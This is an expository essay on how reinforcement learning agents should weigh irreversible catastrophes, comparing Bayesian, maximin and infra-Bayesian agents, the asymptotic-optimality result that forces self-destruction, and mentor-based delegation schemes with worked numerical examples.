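# How much weight a learning agent should give to catastrophe: recklessness, paralysis and the proposals between them

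## The two errors: too little and too much weight on disaster

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a system, called an agent, can learn good behaviour from rewards. The agent takes an action, observes what happens, receives a number that scores the result, and acts again. Whatever produces the observations and rewards is called the environment. The agent does not know at the start which environment it is in, so it has to learn by acting, which sometimes means doing things whose results it cannot foresee. The harm is usually small. A chess program that tries a bad opening loses one game and starts another, but an agent that drives a car or controls a spacecraft can make mistakes that it cannot repair, however skilled it becomes.

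A learning agent that gives no weight to the possibility that an untried action is disastrous will sooner or later take such an action, if one exists. If it gives that possibility too much weight, it will refuse actions that would have served it well, and it will never discover the error, because only taking those actions could reveal it. Computer scientists have met this problem in designing learning agents, philosophers in puzzles about tiny probabilities of huge losses, economists in the debate on climate change, and psychologists in models of anxiety.

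### Agents, priors and traps

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing. It maps the whole history of actions, observations and rewards so far to the next action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give the usual way of scoring one. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, which is called *discounting*: with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times its face value. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards, rescaled so that it can be compared with a single reward. A reward of r at every step forever then has a value of exactly r, because

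$$(1-\gamma)(r+\gamma r+\gamma^2 r+\dots)=r.$$

The agent represents its uncertainty about the environment with a *prior*, which gives each of its hypotheses a weight so that the weights add up to 1. The hypotheses with weight above zero make up the prior's *support*. After each observation, the agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The new weights are the *posterior*. An expected-value agent follows the policy with the highest average value across its hypotheses, with each hypothesis counted by its weight.

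A *trap* is a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which its reward stays low. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines traps in terms of *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knew the true environment. In a trap, regret grows in proportion to time, whatever the agent does next. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues remark that such an environment poses no real danger, because the agent can recover from every mistake.

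Some researchers keep traps in the environment and add a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that can choose an action in the agent's place. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a doctor who oversees a surgical robot and a backup driver in an autonomous car.

### One familiar action and one untried one

Suppose an agent has two actions. The agent knows that the familiar one gives a reward of s per step. The untried one gives 1 per step if it is safe. If it is a trap, it gives −L per step forever, and the agent can never go back. The agent gives the trap a weight of p and safety a weight of 1 − p.

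Staying with the familiar action has a value of s. Trying the other one has a value of 1 with weight 1 − p and of −L with weight p, so its expected value is

$$(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot(-L)=1-p(1+L).$$

The agent tries the untried action when this exceeds s, which happens when

$$p<\frac{1-s}{1+L}.$$

If the agent postpones the attempt by n steps, it gets a weighted average of s and the value of trying, with weights 1 − γⁿ and γⁿ. This average can't exceed the larger of the two values, so the agent gains nothing by waiting and either tries immediately or never tries.

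With s = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5 at L = 0, 0.05 at L = 9 and 0.0005 at L = 999. It does not depend on the discount factor, because a trap that lasts forever is equally bad however patient the agent is. If the bad result lasted only one step and the agent could then return to the familiar action, an agent with γ = 0.99 would try the untried action at any weight below 0.84 for L = 9, and below about 0.048 for L = 999. At L = 999, this threshold is about 95 times the one for a permanent loss of the same size per step.

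Suppose L = 999 and two agents differ only in their priors. One gives the trap a weight of 0.0001, so it values the untried action at 0.9 and takes it. If the action is a trap, the agent loses 999 per step from then on. This is the reckless agent, whose prior gave the catastrophe too little weight or none. The other gives the trap a weight of 0.001, so it values the untried action at 0 and declines it. If the action is safe, the agent forgoes 0.5 per step for the rest of its existence. This is the paralyzed agent, whose prior gave an unrefuted catastrophe too much weight. The regrets are 999.5 and 0.5 per step, and their ratio expresses the threshold as odds. The agent should act only when the odds on the trap are below 0.5 to 999.5, or 1 to 1,999.

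Each agent correctly maximized expected value under its prior, so anyone who objects to what either one did must object to its prior or to the rule of maximizing expected value. Most people would find it hard to say whether 0.0001 or 0.001 better describes their ignorance of an action nobody has tried.

A better learning algorithm cannot solve this problem. In Kosoy's minimal example, there are two possible environments. In the first, action *a* gives a reward of 1 per step and action *b* leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. If the agent has no prior knowledge of which environment it is in, every algorithm has regret proportional to time in at least one of them. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, since an unexplored action might lead to paradise or to disaster. They group the ways of dealing with it into assuming that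 the agent can recover from all errors, giving the agent knowledge in advance, and giving it someone to ask.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a childhood memory. One of them used to wonder whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and sensibly never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing a great deal.

Refusing to explore can be rational even where no trap exists. In an example by the same three researchers, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, and a second action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 after it. The agent puts half of its prior on the hypothesis that the date never comes and spreads the rest over possible dates. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that tries the second action at the first step has a value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step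 100 and gets nothing, the weight on "never" rises to 102/103, and one more attempt is worth at most about 0.455. The agent then stops exploring for good, which is rational given its beliefs. If the date was step 150, it misses the higher reward forever.

### What evidence can move

It is tempting to think that the choice of prior matters only at the beginning, and that experience will correct it. Bayes' rule is easiest to inspect in terms of odds:

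$$\frac{P(\text{trap}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{trap})}{P(\text{safe})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{trap})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{safe})}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, and it is the only place where evidence enters.

If the trap starts with a weight of zero, no observation can raise it, since zero times any number is zero. If the agent then takes the action and falls into the trap, it observes a loss to which its one remaining hypothesis assigned zero probability, and applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. An agent whose hypotheses allow for noise avoids the division but attributes the loss to bad luck. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, point out that the strongest guarantees for Bayesian learners depend on realizability,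 the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. They doubt that any agent in the open world can satisfy it, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex.

A weight above zero does not solve the problem either. As long as the agent keeps to the familiar action, "safe" and "trap" both predict a reward of s, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many steps it takes. An agent that began with odds of 1 to 4 on the trap still has those odds after a lifetime of uneventful experience. The trap is then an unfalsifiable catastrophe hypothesis, one that predicts the same observations as a harmless hypothesis until the agent takes the feared action. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that the posterior equals the prior in a general setting of this kind, as a step toward their dogmatic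 prior, under which any departure from habit brings permanent ruin. They also recall the known result that AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, learns to predict the results of the actions it takes but not, in general, of those it doesn't take. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the point to Bayesian agents in general. A prior that gives positive weight to every hypothesis still does not make an agent explore enough to end up acting optimally, and the prior's bias can last indefinitely. Classes of environments without traps are among the exceptions.

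A partial test lets the agent learn whether the feared action is a trap without taking it, by making an observation that is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Suppose the agent can send a probe that raises an alarm nine times in ten if the action is a trap and one time in ten if it is safe. A quiet probe then has probability 0.1 if the action is a trap and 0.9 if it is safe, so it divides the odds of a trap by nine. If the odds start at 1 to 4, one quiet probe lowers them to 1 to 36, which is enough at L = 9, where the agent needs odds below 1 to 19. At L = 999 the agent needs odds below 1 to 1,999, which takes three independent quiet probes (1 to 2,916).

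Quiet probes can lower the odds of a trap only so far, because some traps may not show up on the probe at all. If a tenth of the weight on the trap belongs to traps of that sort, no number of quiet probes can push the odds below 1 to 40. The agent with L = 9 then goes ahead, but the agent with L = 999 never does. Each probe may also be too weak a test to shift the odds much. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers testers who try to provoke an AI system into harmful output to learn whether it misbehaves once in 1,000 trials or once in 2,000. After 520 trials without any harm, the odds on the more dangerous rate are still 0.77 times what they were at the start. A single harmful output among the 520 would have raised them to 1.54 times their starting value. At these rates, it takes about 4,600 clean trials to cut the odds tenfold.

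An agent can also use a mentor to test whether an untried action is a trap. Kosoy assumes a mentor who never enters a trap and who takes the best action with at least some small probability. Suppose this probability is one in ten. Each time the agent hands over control and the mentor chooses the familiar action, the odds that the untried action is a trap rise by a factor of 1/0.9. The first time the mentor chooses the untried action, those odds drop to zero. The agent can learn this without taking the action itself only because it trusts the mentor, and that trust is also prior knowledge.

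People dispute whether humanity is in the agent's position with respect to unprecedented disasters. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted online in 2026, argues that it is. The writer calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks agree on it, given the evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, because routine observation of orbits bears on it directly. The chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity is not, on this argument, because another year without disaster fits both the theory that disaster is coming and the theory that it is not. The likelihood ratio stays near 1, so the estimate reflects the prior. The writer adds that some news moves rival camps in opposite directions. If an AI model finds many unknown software vulnerabilities, one camp will take it as a sign that capabilities are outrunning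 control, and the other as the warning that will finally make governments act.

A commenter objected with the case of a planet that has never suffered an impact, whose inhabitants see a moon-sized body approaching. The event is unprecedented, but they can use physics to predict the result. The commenter argued that theories of AI disaster similarly rest on claims about algorithms, economics and politics, on which there is abundant evidence, so an ideal reasoner could already settle the dispute. The writer replied that the inhabitants know how impacts work, whereas the two camps on AI disagree about the mechanism. If two theories predict the same history up to today, existing data cannot distinguish them, even with unlimited computing power.

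The algebra in the reply is correct, but it assumes a likelihood ratio of 1. Whether that holds depends on the two hypotheses being compared, and the fact that a disaster has never happened does not establish it. One can always construct a trap that matches the safe world everywhere except at the feared action. But a theory of why a disaster would happen usually has consequences elsewhere, as the commenter says, and these can be used as partial tests. The essay similarly proposes that rival camps agree beforehand on an observable precursor, such as sustained transmission between humans before a new pandemic, and on which way its appearance should move their estimates. The likelihood ratios can then grow and the estimates converge.

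### Choosing by the worst case

If the weights are so hard to justify, an agent might choose without them. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) notes that estimates of AI catastrophe have little empirical evidence behind them and recommends tools for handling uncertainty other than a single probability. The oldest such tool in decision theory is *maximin*, which means choosing the action whose worst result across a set of hypotheses (the ambiguity set) is best, whatever their weights. Aryal and colleagues, whose infra-Bayesian agents follow a version of this rule, reserve it for Knightian uncertainty, where an agent has no grounds for any particular prior.

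The familiar action yields s on both hypotheses, so its worst result is s. The worst result of the untried action is −L. Maximin therefore rules out the untried action whenever the trap yields less than s. The two rules compare as follows when s = 0.5 and the trap has a weight of 0.01.

| L | Expected value of trying | Expected-value agent | Worst result of trying | Maximin agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
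| 0 | 0.99 | tries | 0 | refuses |
| 9 | 0.90 | tries | −9 | refuses |
| 999 | −9 | refuses | −999 | refuses |

The maximin agent would make the same choices if the weight on disaster were one in a billion. This protects it from an overconfident prior, but it also causes paralysis in the first row, where the worst that can happen is an income of 0 instead of 0.5. The agent can still be reckless if the designer leaves the trap out of the ambiguity set. The worst result of trying is then 1, and the agent walks into the trap just as an agent with a zero prior on it would.

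The rule is also open to manipulation. Suppose someone tells the agent, without evidence, that the familiar action will one day lead to a loss of 1,000 per step forever, and the agent adds this hypothesis to its set. The worst result of staying is now −1,000, while the worst result of trying is still −999 at L = 999, so the agent takes the action it had been refusing. An expected-value agent that gave the same hypothesis a probability of one in a million would lower its value for the familiar action by about 0.001 and carry on as before.

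Some rules fall in between. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that nobody knows how to choose a prior from first principles without domain knowledge, and studies agents that assume nature has picked the worst prior for them. If nature may pick any p, the agent in the example stays with the familiar action and collects s. If the designer can confine p to a range, the agent should plan for the upper end and try the untried action only if that end is below (1 − s)/(1 + L). With a range from 0.01 to 0.1, the agent tries the action at L = 0 but not at L = 9, where it would have tried it if certain that p was 0.01.

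## A two-armed bandit with a hidden trap

Aryal and colleagues built a small experiment in which an agent can make either error, and measured the loss from each. The experiment is a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between a few actions, or arms, and its choices never change how the arms behave later.

One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. Otherwise the reward is 0. The agent doesn't know which arm is which. Each run is in either a safe or a risky world. In a risky world, every pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1000. The 0.3 arm behaves the same in both worlds. Any evidence that an arm has the higher chance of reward is therefore also evidence that it is the arm that could lose 1000.

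The published regrets imply that the chance of the large loss is 0.01 per pull and that a run lasts 100 pulls. On those numbers the high-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull in a risky world, which is 9.6 less than the 0.3 from the other arm. In a safe world it is worth 0.4 more. If the agent gives the risky world a weight of w, the expected gain from pulling the high-paying arm is

$$(1-w)\cdot 0.4-w\cdot 9.6=0.4-10w,$$

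so it should pull only if w is below 0.04. This is the threshold for a greedy agent, which looks one pull ahead. An agent that plans for all 100 pulls can afford to be a little bolder, because it can switch arms after the first large loss. In a risky world it would pull the high-paying arm about 63 times on average, at a cost of about 609. In a safe world it would gain 40. Its threshold is 40/649, or about 0.06.

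Because the agent can switch arms, the arm that the paper calls "trapped" is not a trap in the sense of the previous section. A loss of 1000 is very large next to rewards of 0 and 1, but the agent can still earn 0.3 per pull afterwards.

### The world outside the support

An expected-value agent in this bandit needs only a weight on the correct side of 0.04. Aryal and colleagues doubt that a designer can reliably supply one. They base this doubt on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world.

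In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, Kosoy gave the same reason as Aryal and colleagues for expecting this to be the normal case: the world contains the agent, and an agent's hypotheses have to be simpler than the agent itself. A Bayesian agent then has no guarantee that its predictions will converge to the truth.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example with coin flips. A Bayesian assumes that the flips are independent with a fixed unknown bias, and starts out considering all biases equally likely. Suppose the flips actually come in runs of doubling length, with one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the Bayesian gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just been coming up, but the next run is entirely the other side. More data doesn't help, because each run is twice as long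 as the one before.

In her other example, an opponent chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask Bob, who thinks yes and no are equally likely for each. Bob can bet, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong, or he can decline. Any single probability distribution he holds gives one of the answers at least an even chance, so he bets. But the opponent can predict both the true answers and Bob's. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the opponent picks one he will get wrong. He therefore loses an average of 47.5 cents per round (0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475).

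Kosoy's remedy is to let a hypothesis be a convex set of probability distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. Her example is a sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the rest follow no pattern the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to all the bits, whereas an infra-Bayesian one can specify that every second bit is zero and assign no particular probabilities to the rest. The agent then evaluates each option by the worst distribution in the set. In the betting game, the set always includes a distribution in which the questioner chooses the question that the bettor gets wrong, so betting has a negative worst-case value and an infra-Bayesian agent declines.

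The example with the bits is less damaging to Bayesians than it looks. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a mostly sceptical review of the theory, cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. They proved that a Bayesian whose prior covers all computable sequences and favours the simple ones learns to predict the regular bits, even if the others are uncomputable. When the review appeared, it was an open question whether this Bayesian still succeeds if the regular bits are slightly noisy. A well-chosen prior can evidently handle some worlds outside its support, though nobody has shown how far this extends.

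### How the agent chooses and learns

In the trap bandit, the infra-Bayesian agent has two families of hypotheses, safe and risky. Within each family, it assigns ordinary weights to the hypotheses about which arm gives more reward and updates them by Bayes' rule. It assigns no weights to the families themselves.

Suppose that, after the rewards so far, the agent gives a weight of 0.8 in both families to arm 1 being the high-paying arm. In the safe family, arm 1 is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 and arm 2 is worth 0.38. In the risky family, arm 1 is worth 0.8 × (−9.3) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −7.38 and arm 2 is worth −1.62. The agent judges each arm by its lower value, so it pulls arm 2. A greedy Bayesian with the same beliefs about the arms and a weight of 0.01 on the risky family values arm 1 at 0.54 and arm 2 at 0.36, so it pulls arm 1.

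Learning is harder for an agent that plans for the worst case. The obvious method is to update every distribution in the set separately, but as Kosoy told AXRP, this can make the agent abandon its own plans. Suppose a light will turn red or green. If it turns green, the agent receives 2. If it turns red, the agent can accept a gamble or refuse it and get 0. Under Model A, red has a probability of 0.1 and the gamble loses 10. Under Model B, red has a probability of 0.9 and the gamble wins 1.

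| Plan | Value under A | Value under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if red | 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Refuse if red | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.2 |

Of these two plans, maximin favours accepting. But if the light turns red and the agent updates A and B separately, no longer considering the green case, the worst result of accepting is −10, so it refuses the gamble it had planned to take. It has become more timid even though red is evidence against the frightening model, A, under which red had only a one-in-ten chance.

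The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by attaching two numbers to each model. The first is the probability the model gave to what has happened, and the second is the value the agent would have collected, according to that model, on the branches that didn't happen. These are 0.1 and 1.8 under A, and 0.9 and 0.2 under B. After seeing red, the agent therefore makes the same calculation as it did beforehand, and it accepts. A final rescaling, which doesn't affect the ranking of the options, gives a guaranteed reward of 0 the value 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 the value 1.

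When the set contains only one model, that model is the worst case, so the agent should behave like an ordinary Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues tested this on four standard bandits, and the two agents' results were identical.

### What caution and recklessness cost

The experiment compared the infra-Bayesian agent with two kinds of Bayesian agent. The greedy kind always takes the arm with the higher expected value. The other uses *Thompson sampling*, drawing one hypothesis at random in proportion to its weight and acting as if it were true. Regret here is expected regret, so each pull of the trapped arm counts as 9.6 whether or not the large loss occurs on that pull.

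| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Agent's weight on risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.045 | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.045 | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.645 | 624.0 | 960.0 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.080 | 38.4 | 115.2 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 580.8 | 950.4 |
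| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

The greedy Bayesian with a weight of 0.01 is the reckless agent. Its median regret of 624 in mostly risky worlds corresponds to 65 pulls of the trapped arm. Only a loss of 1000 can correct its prior in time. Such a loss is impossible in a safe world, so the first one moves all of the agent's weight to the risky family, and it switches arms. Until then, each pull without a loss lowers the agent's odds that the world is risky by about 1%. The chance of at least one large loss in 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.634, close to the observed rate of 0.645.

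The infra-Bayesian agent and the greedy Bayesian with the correct prior do equally well in these worlds. This is unsurprising, since every weight above 0.04 leads a greedy agent to the same choices, and a Bayesian with a weight of 0.05 would presumably have matched them too. Both agents still pull the trapped arm in some runs. The arms look identical at the start, and in an unlucky run the high-paying arm yields a few zeros early on, so the agent takes it for the harmless one. The 95th percentile corresponds to about 13 pulls of the trapped arm.

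In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent is paralyzed. Its median regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling the low-paying arm 99 times out of 100. The agent learns which arm pays more and uses that knowledge to avoid it. The low-paying arm behaves the same in safe and risky worlds, so pulling it can't reveal which kind of world the agent is in.

The Bayesian's median regret of 0.4 in these worlds makes it look slightly better than it is, because the median doesn't reflect the one world in a hundred that is risky. Regret in those worlds averages about 609, which adds about 6 to the Bayesian's mean. That mean is still far below the infra-Bayesian agent's 39.6. The infra-Bayesian agent has the lower mean regret only when more than about 6% of worlds are risky, the same threshold as for the agent that plans ahead. Choosing between the two by average regret therefore requires an estimate of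 how common risky worlds are, which the infra-Bayesian agent was supposed to make unnecessary. A designer who has no such estimate and wants to limit the largest possible regret has a reason to prefer the infra-Bayesian agent, since it can't lose more than 40 through caution in a safe world.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about worlds outside the prior's support. The reckless Bayesian gave the risky world a positive weight and recovered as soon as it saw a large loss. It was misled by its initial odds on risk, which the experimenters set by hand at 1 to 99 when the true odds were 99 to 1, an error by a factor of 9,801. Likewise, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trapped arm because its designers had put the risky family in its set.

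### An arm that keeps doing better

The same workshop paper has another bandit, in which an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets the arms' reward probabilities at every step. The agent knows only that arm 1's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the two lower bounds and always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if arm 1 does better step after step. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because the mechanism could be making arm 1 attractive only to lower its probability once the agent switches.

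By pulling arm 2, the agent could lose up to 0.3 per step, if arm 1 stays at 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4. An agent committed to arm 1 could lose up to 0.5. But the Bayesians in this comparison started out certain of one pair of chances at a corner of the allowed range. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian who considered all the allowed pairs equally likely would also pull arm 2.

An infra-Bayesian agent can still learn from such a record. In the version that Kosoy described to AXRP, the agent has a prior over many hypotheses, each a set of distributions, and takes the worst case only within each set. The agent in the trap bandit does the reverse, using ordinary weights within each family and taking the worst case across families. The agent in the hostile bandit has just one set. If that agent also gave some weight to the hypothesis that arm 1's chance is always at least 0.6, a long run of good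 results from arm 1 could persuade it to switch. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* sketches a proof that agents can learn any collection of bandit hypotheses of this kind. The agent only has to play the arm with the best average so far and try the others less and less often. Its regret per step, measured against the best result that the true hypothesis guarantees, then shrinks towards zero. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) bounds regret for a much wider class of problems in which nature may choose any distribution from a set, though its upper and lower bounds don't meet.

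This kind of agent also depends on its list of hypotheses. The same reviewer imagines one that knows a hot stove burns and expects the worst from everything it has no rule for. When it finds a coin in its pocket on a sunny day, none of its hypotheses can explain so much good luck, so all of them are refuted and it has no reason left to keep its hand off the stove. The reviewer calls the example somewhat unfair, since a richer set of rules could account for the good luck, but doesn't know how rich it would have to be.

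The theory also does not solve the problem of real traps. An infra-Bayesian learner fails, as a Bayesian one does, on the pair of worlds in which one unexplored action leads to heaven and the other to hell. The proofs that infra-Bayesian agents can learn assume that they can always get from any state to any other. Robust Markov decision processes, which apply worst-case reasoning to problems with many states, do allow for actions with lasting consequences. But the agents of Aryal and colleagues have so far faced only problems with a single state, where they cannot get stuck.

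## Agents whose priors leave catastrophes out

An agent that can get stuck is safest if its prior allows for that possibility. Much of reinforcement learning theory rules out getting stuck by assuming ergodicity. An agent whose prior gives weight only to ergodic worlds treats every loss as temporary.

### Worlds where every mistake can be undone

Suppose an agent has 100 untried actions, each with a 1% chance of being a trap. All of its hypotheses are ergodic, so it expects to recover from any action, losing only some reward in the process. A patient agent will accept that loss because it is temporary, while the benefit of finding the best action lasts forever. It therefore tries all 100 actions, and the probability that none of them is a trap is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With 1,000 such actions, the probability is about 1 in 23,000.

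An agent whose prior includes traps would usually stop exploring sooner. Suppose it has found an action that yields 0.9 per step, no action yields more than 1, and another attempt has a 1% chance of leading to a trap that yields −9 per step forever. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.9 per step, no more than the action it already has. The ergodic agent keeps exploring to gain at most 0.1 per step.

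Falling into a trap doesn't correct the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent starts out thinking that its chance of escape at each step is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so it gives no weight to a chance of exactly zero. After n failed attempts, it puts the chance that the next one succeeds at 1/(n + 2), which is one in a thousand after 998 failures. The estimate keeps falling, but the agent never concludes that the trap is permanent.

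The assumption takes several forms. Plaut and colleagues explain that some theorists require every state to be reachable from every other, while others return the agent to its starting point at regular intervals. A less obvious form is to compare the agent only with the best policy from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent that has walked into Hell is a success, since all actions there are equally bad. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for a broad enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration.

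None of this matters for a program that learns in a simulator, but Cohen and colleagues are concerned with what happens when such algorithms leave it. Many algorithms assume that noise follows a bell curve, and when it doesn't, they often perform only slightly worse. An algorithm that assumes ergodicity can fail completely when the assumption is wrong, because it disregards irreversible failure. Cohen and colleagues draw a comparison with childhood, when parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that she may break an arm but not her neck, until she can judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

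### Why an agent that must learn everything destroys itself

Cohen and colleagues prove that putting traps back into the prior's support doesn't solve the problem if the designer also requires the agent to eventually act optimally in every environment.

The requirement they study is *asymptotic optimality*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an environment counts if a computer program can calculate its probabilities. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment ν,

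$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

Here h is the agent's history before step t, the first term is the best value any policy could achieve from that point, and the second is the value of the agent's own policy. The weak version requires only that the average gap between them shrink to zero. Both values start from the agent's current position, so an agent in a trap meets the requirement, since the best policy from inside the trap does just as badly. Asymptotic optimality is therefore much weaker than low regret, which compares the agent's performance with what was possible at the beginning.

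The theorem also needs the *No Heaven Assumption*, that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, which would mean near-maximal rewards forever. The assumption still allows a reward of 1 on every second step, for example, because a patient agent's value is then only about one half.

Suppose that a lever has given the agent an electric shock on each of three pulls, and that the agent never pulls it again. Another possible environment behaves exactly like the true one until the fourth pull and then gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. A program can compute this environment, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in it too. Pulling the lever is the best policy there and has a value of 1. The agent never pulls it, so it collects the same rewards as in the true environment, where its value stays below 1. The difference never shrinks to zero, so the agent is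 not asymptotically optimal.

The same argument works if the agent stops after any finite number of pulls, so it must pull the lever infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues prove that it must also take every finite, computable course of action infinitely often, starting from every recognizable situation that keeps recurring.

Suppose that some recurring situation always offers a course of action with at least a probability ε of destroying the agent. The agent follows that course infinitely often, and its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. It therefore destroys itself with probability 1, unless the opportunities stop coming. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if it no longer has any recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Being incapacitated would not handicap a chess program, but an advanced agent in the real world would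 have lost most of its abilities. Cohen and colleagues point out that even a pen gives a person the capacity to destroy himself, as staff at mental hospitals know.

The theorem covers any event, not only destruction. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker, that the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

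The theorem gives no time by which any of this must happen. An agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t never stops exploring, but it explores only about 14 times in its first million steps. If each exploration had a 1% chance of destroying it, it would survive those steps with probability 0.87. But an agent that explores this rarely can miss features of the environment that seldom appear, so it is not asymptotically optimal in general.

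### Traps in the support, and still reckless

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq, whose prior gives some weight to every computable environment, including those with traps, and more weight to simpler ones. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, so the theorem applies to it.

Inq's complete prior doesn't protect it, because of how it explores. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn about which environment it is in. Suppose that taking an action would immediately reveal whether it is a trap. If the agent gives a weight of 0.5 to the action being a trap, it expects to gain one bit of information. If the weight is 0.01, it expects about 0.08 bits. The agent is therefore most likely to explore an action when it is least sure whether the action is fatal, and the size of the possible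 loss doesn't affect this calculation.

AIXI, the idealized Bayesian agent, has a prior with the same support as Inq's, but it chooses actions only to maximize expected reward. It isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given their theorem. The difference in recklessness between the two agents must therefore come from their rules for exploring.

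The three researchers also tested this in a simulated ten-by-ten grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Other cells held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. The researchers ran Inq and two weakly asymptotically optimal agents, one of which used Thompson sampling. Each agent initially gave every cell a 25% chance of being a trap, higher than the true 20%, but the agents still explored until they fell into one.

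A fourth agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. The mentor in the test knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and earned more than its mentor and the other agents. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that Mentee asks for help falls to zero and that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. The safety guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can still enter a trap if it wrongly infers from its experience that the way is clear.

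### A short list of worlds and an adviser

Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* keeps traps in the prior's support but restricts which ones. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, all weighted equally. Each specifies how the environment responds to actions and how the adviser (Kosoy's term for the mentor) behaves. Kosoy assumes that in every hypothesis the adviser avoids traps and sometimes takes the best action.

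The agent divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random in proportion to its weight and starts following the best policy for that hypothesis. Before every action, it checks whether the adviser sometimes takes that action in that state under every remaining hypothesis. If any hypothesis rules the action out, the agent hands the decision to the adviser. The agent also permanently drops any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η.

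This gives a guarantee in a world with traps, which Kosoy believed to be the first of its kind. If the agent plans over a horizon of H steps, its total regret grows no faster than the 3/4 power of H, and the number of times it delegates grows like the 1/4 power. Leaving constants aside, a horizon of 10,000 steps gives a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations. The constants are not small, though. The bound on regret grows with the 1.5 power of the number of hypotheses, so doubling that number requires a horizon about 64 times longer for the same guarantee per step.

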